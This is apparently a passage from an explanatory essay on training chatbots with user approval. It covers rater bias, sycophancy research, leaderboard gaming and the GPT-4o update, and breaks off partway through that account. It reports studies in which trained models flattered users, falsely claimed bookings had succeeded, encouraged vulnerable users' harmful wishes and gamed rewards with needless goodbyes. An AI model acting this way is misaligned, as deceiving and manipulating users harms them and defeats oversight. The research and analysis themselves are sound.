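Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' ratings. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention it less. Most customers save a few seconds of reading, but some of the others miss information they needed to afford college.

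A simpler invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that a chatbot can answer a question in a plain way or a warmer way. Compared with the plain answer, the warmer one is worth 1 to 90% of users and costs the remaining 10% of users 10 each, perhaps because it reassures them about something they ought to worry about. The average effect is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1

If everyone votes for the answer that is better for them, the warmer answer gets 90% approval. A model that starts out equally likely to give either answer then gives the warmer one 90% of the time at β = 1, and more than 99.9% of the time at β = 0.25, even though the warmer answer makes users worse off on average.

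If the minority lost only 1 each, the average effect would be +0.8 and the ratings would be the same. So the developer can't tell from these votes whether the warmer answer does good or harm. If the minority don't notice the harm, they may also vote for the warmer answer, which would raise approval to 100% while the average effect stayed at −0.1.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) reaches a similar result for voters who usually, but not always, pick what is better for them. Under its assumptions, users who gain 1 pick the warmer answer 73% of the time, and users who lose 10 almost never do. Approval falls to 66%, but the warmer answer still gets the higher score. More generally, if a minority loses M for every 1 that the majority gains, ordinary training favours the wrong answer whenever M is at least 3 and the majority's share is between 70% and 1 − 1/M. The invented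 example is at the edge of that range.

One of several proposed repairs, from Aouad and colleagues, fits the scores only to which answer wins each comparison and ignores the margin. This ranks answers correctly by average value if users' tastes are spread symmetrically around the average. In a simulation with artificial users modelled on real ones, it cut disagreement with the population's true preferences from 12% to 8%. It would not help in the 90/10 example, where tastes are lopsided and the majority wins either way.

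Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how far RLHF can fall short of the best achievable average value for users. They describe ordinary RLHF as serving a "mythical" user whose tastes best explain everyone's votes. Let t be how sharply people's choices respond to differences in value, with values between 0 and 1. If t is 10, RLHF can deliver as little as about a tenth of the best achievable average, and even less when training has to keep the model close to its starting point. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a vote, and guarantees about a fifth. No method that gets only one comparison from each user can guarantee more. These are worst cases, and the theory doesn't show how often real users' disagreements produce them.

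A developer can do better if it knows which ratings came from the same person. Shirali and colleagues show that even pairs of ratings from the same user allow a partial correction. In the noisy version of the example, someone who rejects warm answers every time probably cares more than someone who picks them three times in four. A company whose users log in could link their ratings, though this would reduce their privacy. The method would still treat consistency as strength of feeling, when a user may choose British spelling every time without caring much about it.

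Maximising average welfare is also open to objection. It requires someone to compare one person's gain with another's loss. Hutt, who wanted each person's preferences to have equal influence, might have accepted the 90% vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. If strong feelings count for more, people have a reason to exaggerate them. Raters can also manipulate Borda by marking down a strong rival to help their favourite.

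### People who never rate

Users' ratings leave out third parties, such as a plumber whose customer asks a chatbot to write a scathing review of him. A better way of combining the ratings would not help him, because his preferences are not among them.

Conitzer and colleagues propose starting from everyone an AI system will affect. Since a developer can't consult all of them, it could draw a representative sample, as the organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let people elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. Small children and animals would need others to speak for them. Conitzer and colleagues expect this to produce fairer systems, better answers to factual questions and wider acceptance, but their position paper doesn't test these predictions.

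The plumber could also benefit from a limit on harm. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find the model that does the most good overall without making any person or group worse off by more than a set amount. If the warmer answer in the earlier example cost each member of the minority 5, its average effect would be +0.4, and a developer that maximises the average would always give it. If no group may lose more than 2 on average, the developer can give that answer at most 40% of the time. The calculation needs an estimate of the harm, which for the plumber has to come from a source other than the customer's rating.

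Wojtowicz and colleagues also look for rules under which nobody gains by lying about what they want. One such rule is to pick a participant at random and follow her preferences, but in the 90/10 example this would choose the warmer answer nine times out of ten.

A written rule is probably the more practical protection for most third parties. A developer can forbid its chatbot to present an unproven accusation against a named person as fact, without estimating how much harm each accusation does. The rules could come from the public through collective constitutional AI, in which a representative outside group chooses the principles and an AI system applies them to particular answers. But Halpern and colleagues observe that, with any constitution, people still have to combine their different principles into one document, and someone has to interpret it when two principles conflict. The company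 also usually decides which public to sample. A chatbot with users in a hundred countries affects people in all of them, and a panel of Americans can't speak for those who live elsewhere.

### Does personalisation solve the disagreement?

If a chatbot could tell which users the warmer answer would hurt, it could give them the plain answer and everyone else the warmer one, raising the average effect from −0.1 to +0.9. No rule for choosing a single answer can match that, so personalisation is the obvious solution for matters of taste, such as the length of a summary.

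It is difficult to tell which users false reassurance harms, because someone it harms may still like it. A model that learns from her own ratings will then give her more of it. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which proposes a method for training personalised reward models, acknowledges that they can reinforce a user's biases and push her preferences to extremes. Personalised reward models are also easier for the chatbot to exploit, because each one learns from so few ratings.

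Evidence that personalisation increases flattery is mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* tested 14 models and found that adding a matching profile of the user just before her question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also found more agreement when models had a stored profile of the user, but not in OpenAI's GPT 5.1. This exception suggests that a chatbot giving personal advice can take account of how a user sees herself and still criticise her plan. Both studies gave models information about the user when they answered, so neither shows what would happen if a developer trained a separate reward model on each person's ratings.

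Personalisation also doesn't help the plumber, who may be worse off if every customer's chatbot shares that customer's grievances. Some answers should be the same for everyone. Shirali and colleagues argue that a single model may be preferable where a widely accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. For example, users may differ in how gently they want to be told that two medicines interact, but the interaction is a fact that doesn't depend on their preferences.

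Somebody therefore has to decide which of users' differing preferences a chatbot may follow, and this raises the same kind of disagreement. People who agree that each user should get the tone they like may still disagree about whether a user who asks for news from only one side should get it. Her ratings can't settle that, because they would only show whether she liked the answer.

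## What user ratings measure and who gives them

A thumbs up shows that somebody liked an answer. How far it also shows that the answer was good depends on how often people like bad ones:

odds that an approved answer is good = odds before the rating × P(approval | good answer) / P(approval | bad answer)

If raters approve 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, each approval triples the odds that the answer is good. If they approve 90% of both, an approval doesn't change the odds. Rater bias therefore does the most damage when it leads raters to approve bad answers nearly as often as good ones.

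### Agreement with the rater's own view

People tend to look harder for faults in a claim they disagree with, so raters check an answer less closely when it shares their opinion. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) took 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset of crowdworkers' choices. They used GPT-4 to label how the answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user, and then predicted the workers' choices from the labels. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, but the workers also favoured truthful answers.

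Sharma and colleagues also showed crowdworkers 266 misconceptions, each with a persuasive answer that endorsed it and another that corrected it and explained why. The workers usually preferred the correction, though less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. Because they were judging somebody else's misconceptions, the experiment tested how well people spot a persuasive falsehood rather than how much they enjoy hearing their own opinions.

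*From Preference Data to Personalization* separates agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. Some of its raters judged answers to their own prompts on Chatbot Arena, a public website where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The researchers compared these votes with the choices of Anthropic's crowdworkers, who imagined they had written the prompts, and of annotators in five countries who worked on a dataset called Community Alignment.

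| Raters | Preferred answer agreed more with the user | Agreed equally | Agreed less | Difference | Difference when the user made an invalid moral claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena users | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment annotators | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall differences are small and partly harmless. Chatbot Arena users favoured agreement by 14.2 points when their factual claims were valid, as anyone who prefers correct answers would. The last column is more worrying because it covers cases such as a user who wrongly blames a friend for a quarrel. Stakes also had opposite effects on the two larger groups. Between low-stakes and high-stakes claims, the preference for agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points among Arena users but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 among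 crowdworkers. People may want reassurance more when the problem is their own, but the comparison can't establish this because the datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that answered them. A language model graded all the answers, although it matched the majority of human graders on 92% of 299 test items.

### Length, format and confident tone

Checking an answer's content takes work, so users may judge its quality by its length and layout, which they can see at a glance. They may also favour a confident tone, because someone who doesn't know the subject may read an honest "probably" as weakness. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) cites earlier research in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive or verbose.

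In August 2024 Chatbot Arena's operators estimated how much style affected its votes by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b) + γ · (style of a − style of b))

Here r is the strength of the model that wrote the answer, and style covers the answer's length and its use of headings, lists and bold type. γ gives each of these features a weight, estimated from the votes. Length had by far the largest effect. When two models were equally strong, an answer one standard deviation longer won about 56% of the time. With style held constant, small models such as GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

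Adjusting the ranking for length can err in the other direction, by undervaluing answers that are long because they contain more useful material. To tell padding from useful material, a developer would have to compare a long and a short version of the same content.

### Errors that raters miss

Wen and colleagues tested whether people could tell when a model was wrong, before and after its RLHF training. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They could read the passage, and a model argued for one of the answers. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run tests on it. The researchers paid bonuses for correct judgements.

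RLHF raised evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, while the share of correct answers barely changed. On the reading task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose after RLHF from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model trained on other people's judgements of similar arguments, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. On the programming task, that share rose by 18.3 percentage points.

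This makes approval weaker evidence that an answer is right. If half the answers are right and evaluators accept 85% of the right ones both before and after RLHF, then at the first pair of error rates they approve more answers after RLHF, but the share of approved answers that are right falls from 67% to 57%.

The evaluators' comments help explain the change. On the reading task, the trained models cherry-picked or invented evidence and made consistent but false arguments. On the programming task, they wrote less readable code that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to use but failed harder ones. The models were small and the time limits were tight, so the exact figures may not carry over to current products. But the evaluators were paid to find errors and could consult the source, while most users check less before rating a response.

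Users sometimes can't see the relevant facts. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that tries to book a flight with a tool that returns an error. The user sees only the chatbot's reply, so if it tells her that the booking succeeded, she has no reason to be dissatisfied until she finds out at the airport that it failed.

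They also list short-sightedness among the causes of misleading feedback. For example, participants in Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment lowered their ratings of the misleading assistant once they learned the outcome. Early ratings can also be unfair to good answers. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (*Reading Between the Lines*, 2025) point out that a correct answer may frustrate a programmer who doesn't understand it.

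### Who gives the ratings

Users rarely rate AI output. Nam and colleagues examined nine weeks of logs from 372 developers at Google who used a coding assistant. The developers gave a thumbs up or down to about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, which the researchers attribute to the developers' reluctance to interrupt their work. According to *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), users of an AI tool that reviews research papers voted on 2.5% of its comments. Users respond more often when asked directly for a rating. Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution*, studied 30,000 conversations with an assistant for cooking and DIY on Amazon's Alexa. The assistant asked for a score from one to five at the end, and users gave a score in 16.7% of conversations. Users of Meta's assistant give hearts even less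 often.

A large product would still collect plenty of ratings at these rates, but the raters are not a random sample of users. Suppose that 90% of users are satisfied with an answer, but only 0.5% of satisfied users rate it, compared with 3% of dissatisfied ones. Then only 60% of the ratings are positive. Now suppose that a new version opens with a warmer greeting, which satisfies no additional users but prompts satisfied users to rate twice as often. The positive share rises to 75%, and an A/B test based on these ratings would wrongly show a large improvement.

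Real ratings show several kinds of selection:

- Strong feelings. The Alexa scores clustered at one and five, which suggests that people mostly bothered to answer after a very good or very bad experience.
- Purpose. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) describes two software surveys in which many satisfied customers left negative comments, probably because they hoped the company would fix something.
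- Frequent use. In a survey of chatbot users that *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports, 81.4% of those who finished the questionnaire used chatbots daily, compared with 28.7% of those who gave up partway. The two groups' satisfaction with ChatGPT did not differ significantly, but only 20 people in the second group had rated it.
- Change over time. Conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs or decisions became more common among rated Claude conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues, who found this in their 2026 study, could not say why. One possibility is that as models made fewer basic mistakes, fewer people left ratings to complain about them, and personal conversations made up more of what remained.

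A company can give extra weight to responses from groups that rarely respond, so that the sample matches the known mix of users, as was done in the software surveys. This can correct for characteristics the company has on record, such as how often someone uses the product, but not for mood, because the company has no record of the moods of people who didn't respond.

AI developers can avoid relying on people who volunteer ratings by using signals that every user produces. Nam and colleagues used a language model to judge the mood of each software developer's next message and detected emotion in about 8% of turns, most of it negative. The model's labels matched those of human readers in 75% of a checked sample. Behaviour must be interpreted with similar care. Conversations in which software developers sounded unhappy lasted about ten turns, compared with six for happy ones and four for neutral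 ones, so a company that rewarded long conversations would have favoured the unhappy ones.

### Manipulated ratings

Some people rate strategically. A seller might want a chatbot to recommend his mattresses, an activist might want it to repeat her side's claims, and a prankster might want it to misbehave. Williams and colleagues list such deliberate steering among the reasons user feedback misleads.

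Because honest ratings are so rare, a small campaign of fake ones can have a large effect. If a chatbot gives 100,000 answers about mattresses and users rate 0.6% of them, it receives 600 ratings. Sixty fake ratings would come from a tiny fraction of the conversations but make up 9% of all ratings on that subject. Companies can require accounts, limit the weight of each account's ratings and look for groups that vote alike. These checks may also discard ratings from sincere people with unusual tastes, since a community of users who all dislike an answer for the same good reason can look like a campaign.

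### Votes on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena (later LMArena) ranks models by public vote, and companies quote the ranking in their advertising. Voters write their own prompts and don't know which models they are comparing, so brand loyalty has little influence. Companies still have a strong incentive to find out what voters like.

In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download, and publicised a score that put it second on LMArena's leaderboard. The score came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, and it published more than 2,000 of the votes, many of them for long, chatty answers full of emojis. The downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

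Later that month, Shivalika Singh and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the rules favoured large companies, which could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. LMArena replied that it had announced its policy on private testing in 2024 and that the paper contained factual errors. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

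Testing many versions can help a company through luck and through selection for whatever voters enjoy. If 27 equally good versions have scores that vary at random by about 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high. New votes after the release will correct that error, but they won't remove the gain from selection, because new voters enjoy the same things. The fall from second to 32nd looks much too large for luck alone. It shows how much a company can gain in mass voting by adjusting a model's manner, even when voters don't know whose model they are reading.

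### Users compared with paid annotators

Users and annotators are prone to different errors:

| Source of error | Users rating their own chats | Paid annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | They often hold the opinion in question | They have less at stake, though they may share the opinion |
| Length and format | Padding wastes their own time, but they may skim | Guidelines can tell them to ignore it |
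| Undetected errors | They know their own circumstances but seldom check facts | They have time and perhaps expertise, but must guess at the circumstances |
| Early judgement | They could rate again later | They never live with the consequences |
| Selection | They volunteer, often after extreme experiences | The company chooses them and what they rate |
| Manipulation | Anyone can open an account | The company can vet them, but they may rate to please it |

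Ferreira and colleagues had three annotators read 100 transcripts from the Alexa assistant and score each one from the user's point of view, then compared those scores with the users' own. When scores were sorted into positive and negative, the annotators agreed with each other 80% of the time but with the user only 61% of the time. Kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete, was 0.59 among the annotators and 0.22 between annotators and users.

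The researchers attribute the gap to annotators' stricter standards. But they had chosen 20 conversations at each user score from one to five, so the users' average was 3.0. The annotators' average was only slightly lower, at 2.7, so stricter standards can't fully explain the gap. The two groups disagreed mainly about which conversations had gone well. The annotators could read the whole conversation but didn't know, as the user did, whether dinner had turned out all right. All three annotators lacked this information, so their agreement with each other doesn't show that they were right.

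Hired people also tend to make different requests from customers. In crowdworkers' cooking and DIY conversations, 47.5% of actions were complex, compared with 8.8% among real Alexa users. The crowdworkers' messages averaged 12.8 words, and the Alexa users' averaged 2.9. A developer that relies entirely on hired people may be measuring how well its model handles conversations that few customers have.

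### Users who notice sycophancy

Raters can discount flattery only if they recognise it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines how people discussed it in 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum between July and December 2025. The most obvious sign was praise at the start of an answer, and one user described screaming inwardly each time the chatbot complimented a technical question before answering it. Others tested for flattery by proposing a bad business idea on purpose, putting the same question to another company's chatbot, or rewording a question to see whether the answer flipped. Some users then wrote standing instructions asking for criticism, while others switched to a rival chatbot or learned to skip the first sentence.

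Noshin and colleagues estimated that about 9.5% of the Reddit discussion they studied was negative about sycophancy and related behaviour, and 10.0% was positive. The positive comments often came from people who had found comfort in it during a crisis. The estimates rely on matching lists of words, and people who discuss flattery on Reddit are unlikely to be typical users.

Most of these methods reveal sycophancy only across several answers. Someone rating a single reply hasn't also asked the question the other way round, so even a sceptical user may reward sycophantic agreement that a test would have revealed. Users may also reward flattery they recognise. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie et al., 2025) cites experiments in which people rated a computer more highly for flattering them even when they knew the praise was insincere. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic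 AI* (2026) describes research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and thought them less biased.

Research on sycophancy has often ignored what users perceive. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, reviewed the common ways of measuring it, such as asking "Are you sure?" after a correct answer and checking whether the model changes its answer. None of the studies they reviewed measured whether people experienced the behaviour as flattery. They suggest that researchers who don't measure this should use a term such as "agreeableness bias". The criticism matters less for factual errors, because telling a user that a false claim is true is a fault whether or not she feels flattered. It matters more for tone, because one person may find a sentence fawning that another finds polite, and a third-party grader can't settle which it was.

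### Tasks on which users judge well

User ratings are most trustworthy when users can see the result before rating it and the answer doesn't bear on their opinions, as with a joke or a rewritten email. The Alexa scores averaged 4.17 among people who completed a recipe or repair and 3.05 among those who never started one, so they partly reflected whether the assistant had helped.

Users with a stake in an answer can still rate it well if they know the subject. The people who used the AI paper reviewer were probably researchers reading criticism of their own work, and may have been tempted to vote down any comment that hurt. Yet 71% of the comments they voted down were false alarms, nitpicks or unreasonable demands for detail, and another 6% came from errors in reading the file. They knew their papers well enough to tell when a criticism was wrong. A patient reading about her symptoms, or a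 man asking whether his sister owes him an apology, has as much at stake but is less able to check the answer. A developer can learn from their ratings whether the answer was clear and kind, but it needs a doctor to judge the diagnosis, and probably needs to hear the sister's account of the quarrel.

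## What training on user approval does to a model's answers

Many of the biases in users' ratings are small, but training can turn a small bias into a large change in what a model writes. The cause is the exponential in the exact solution to the training objective, also called the optimal policy:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

As before, π₀ is the starting model's probability for an answer, r is the reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. In the earlier example with two answers, this formula turned a 60% preference among users into a 98% share of the model's answers at β = 0.1.

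### Users' approval against another reward

Companies usually combine approval with other rewards, so an answer has to win on the total. In an invented example, a user asks what a chatbot thinks of her plan to leave her job and sell candles. The model can write a candid answer, that the business would probably lose money, or a flattering one, and it starts out equally likely to write either. The main reward, for accuracy and helpfulness, gives the candid answer 1.0 and the flattering answer 0.6. The reward for users' approval gives them 0.4 and 0.9. The developer puts a weight w on users' approval and 1 − w on the main reward. With β = 0.05, the results are:

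| Weight on users' approval | Total for candid answer | Total for flattering answer | Flattering share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.03% |
| 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 7% |
| 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 73% |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 94% |

At a weight of 0.3, flattery is still fairly rare, so a developer might conclude that users' approval is safe to include. The two answers tie at a weight of about 0.44, and small changes near that point have a large effect. Raising the weight from 0.4 to 0.5 more than doubles the share of flattering answers.

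The share in the last column is σ((0.9w − 0.4)/β), so a larger β makes the change more gradual without moving the weight at which the two answers tie. With β = 0.5, the flattering share rises only from 31% at a weight of 0 to 52% at a weight of 0.5. But a strong penalty also stops the model from learning candour from the main reward. At a weight of 0, the flattering share was only 0.03% with the earlier, smaller β.

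The result also depends on how often the starting model flatters. If it does so 1% of the time instead of half the time, a weight of 0.5 raises the share to only about 3% at β = 0.05. Real training only approximates the formula, so these figures illustrate a mechanism but don't predict how any product will behave.

### Which behaviour training amplifies

Most prompts have countless possible answers, with a wide range of scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens in this general case. They count an answer as sycophantic if it endorses a mistaken belief that the user has expressed or implied, and prove that

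change in the rate of agreement = Cov(agreement, e^(r/β)) / Z(x)

Agreement is 1 for an answer that endorses the mistake and 0 for one that doesn't. The covariance, Cov, is positive when agreeing answers are more common among the starting model's highest-scoring answers than among its answers overall. If the starting model almost never agrees with the mistake, the covariance is close to zero and training has little agreement to amplify.

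Average scores can be misleading because the exponential gives extra weight to the highest-scoring answers. Suppose that half of the starting model's answers are candid and all score 0.5. The other half are flattering, and 90% of those score 0.3 while the remaining 10% are exceptionally persuasive and score 1.0. Flattering answers score lower on average, at 0.37. With β = 1, training lowers their share from 50% to 47%. With β = 0.1, it raises their share to 94%. A developer who sees flattery fall after light training could therefore see it rise after harder training.

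The reward model learns its bias from raters, but only from pairs in which one answer agrees with a user's mistake and the other corrects it. Shapira and colleagues show that, when the Bradley–Terry formula fits the ratings, agreement gets the higher average score if its average log-odds of winning such pairs, log(P/(1 − P)), is positive, where P is its probability of winning. A few corrections that raters overwhelmingly prefer can therefore outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. If agreement wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, it wins 54% overall, yet its average log-odds is slightly negative and correction scores higher.

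To test how often publicly available reward models favour agreement, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's wrong guess or a challenge to a previous answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. The answers endorsing the mistake had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers also tested best-of-N selection, which generates N answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Increasing N produced more sycophancy on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and less on the others.

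Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when people rate answers to their own prompts, because they are likely to share any mistake in those prompts. The comparison of Chatbot Arena's users with Anthropic's crowdworkers supports this for invalid moral claims but not overall.

They also propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that endorses a mistaken belief, and they calculate the smallest λ that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the candle example at a weight of 0.5, a penalty of 0.05 on the flattering answer is enough to restore its share to 50%. Half the answers are still flattering because the correction only prevents training from making the starting model worse. It also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when an answer endorses a belief by omission. They didn't test this correction in training, but they cite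 an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

### Training on simulated users

Approval can reward worse things than agreement. Williams and colleagues trained a model on the ratings of simulated users, some of whom it could influence into approving of harmful answers. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training, and repeated the following steps:

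1. The model replies to simulated users in conversations whose openings another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, has written.
2. A language model playing the user rates each reply.
3. The researchers keep the conversations with the highest and lowest ratings.
4. Training makes the model more likely to write replies like the best-rated ones and less likely to write replies like the worst-rated ones. The method, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, works with single ratings and doesn't need pairs.
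5. The new model goes back to step 1, until its ratings stop improving.

They built four settings:

| Setting | What the simulated user's ratings reward | What the trained model did |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as drinking or stealing | Encouraged the wish |
| Booking help | Not hearing that the booking tool failed | Claimed success, changed the subject or talked the user out of booking |
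| Advice on an action | A pleasant experience after trying something harmful | Left out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's politics | Agreed strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Similar behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

In these first experiments, every simulated user rated harmful answers highly. That is plausible for booking, because users cannot see that the tool has failed, but not for therapy, where many people would appreciate an uncomfortable truth. In a further therapy experiment, the researchers made only 2% of users vulnerable people who rewarded harmful answers. The model learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate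 advice.

Ratings from 98% of users don't protect the other 2%, because the optimal policy sets the probability of each answer separately for each prompt. The majority's ratings therefore restrain the model only where it can't distinguish the two groups. A chatbot that remembers previous conversations has more information for distinguishing them. Paid annotators who grade strangers' chats are less exposed, because the model has no information about them individually and can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

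Harm to so few people is also hard to detect. The trained models often scored about the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language as they had before training, and their scores did not differ when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither was reliable. One was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour in therapy conversations fell only slightly. The models did better on the standard tests, however, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

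The other was to have GPT-4o-mini, a model from OpenAI, read the conversations and veto harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the versions tried worked best in every setting. In therapy talk and politics, the filter caught most of the obvious harm, but the model still learned to behave badly from the borderline cases that got through. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely confirming bookings, but the model learned instead to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. That is harder to spot than a false confirmation, which a traveller would eventually discover.

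These experiments show what training can do if ratings reward harm, but not how many real users give such ratings. The researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users and, in the therapy experiment, decided which of them would be gullible. They acknowledge that their advice setting is unrealistic because the harmful action always turns out pleasantly. The conversations lasted only one or two turns. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to show whether manipulation gets worse in longer ones. The models were small by the standards of 2026. Repeating the study with real people would have been expensive and, in settings involving drugs or violence, ethically difficult.

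Later work with real people supports parts of the argument. Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant misled human participants as well as simulated ones, and the 2026 study of rated Claude conversations suggests that some people approve of answers that may harm them. Neither study tested whether a model trained on real users' ratings would single out vulnerable users.

Simulated users may also become part of ordinary training. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) cites a growing body of research suggesting that optimising language models with simulated users has substantial promise. If a company trains a product this way, flaws in the simulation will affect the product's real users.

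### Hearts on Meta's assistant

Han and colleagues tested training on user approval with Meta's assistant. They chose heart reactions as the measure of approval partly because users who gave more of them tended to come back. When the share of hearts in a user's first-day feedback was ten percentage points higher, the user's odds of being active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs up, the figure was 5%. These are correlations, and people who already liked the assistant may have been more likely both to react positively and to return.

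The researchers' reward model, P[Love], predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts each version received in live tests. The model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so the researchers expected it to improve only the assistant's tone and style.

They then trained three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts.

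| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The gains in hearts come from a live test with at least a million prompts for each version. Hearts are rare, so a 28% increase means roughly 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The moderate version's gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from less than 1% to almost 19%.

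Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. Those percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between scores are meaningful in the Bradley–Terry formula. A gap of 0.25 implies that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. They would prefer it to the moderate version's about 52% of the time. Safety violations, measured on prompts designed to provoke them, rose by similar amounts in both versions. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even a justified one, so optimising for hearts can conflict with safety.

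The goodbyes are the clearest sign that the model was exploiting the reward. People often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The reward model learned this association without the reason behind it. The aggressive version sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and it repeatedly said goodbye to one user who typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The model was gaming feedback without flattering users, which probably didn't help the company, because repeated goodbyes don't encourage users to stay.

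Han and colleagues see training on users' reactions as a workable way to align a model with the people it serves. They think the moderate version struck a healthy balance because it gained hearts with only a small loss of helpfulness and without the repetitive goodbyes. Answers became more cheerful but not longer, and the largest gains came in role play, relationship support and casual company, where a warm manner may be much of what the user wants. They also found that developers could use P[Love] without training on it, to predict when a new version would please users less.

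The experiment supports the researchers' claim that a small weight on approval can change a model's tone without badly damaging its other qualities. It is weaker evidence that users were better off, because the live test counted heart taps, and a more affectionate assistant may get more of them without serving users better. The researchers also did not report a live measure of whether answers had become less accurate.

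### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' choices before the update that made the model notorious. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reprints a Wall Street Journal report on the practice by Sam Schechner and colleagues. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Staff called this "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Early versions that relied heavily on LUPO did little better than others on internal tests of science and reasoning, but far better than expected with voters on LM Arena. The method also produced a large rise in daily users, which encouraged engineers to keep using it in later updates. Some staff had warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe.

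Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. Their account and OpenAI's agree on most of the sequence of events.

In early 2025 OpenAI was preparing another update to GPT-4o, with better memory and fresher data. Its engineers also added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users gave in ChatGPT. They produced many versions and chose a handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return each day.

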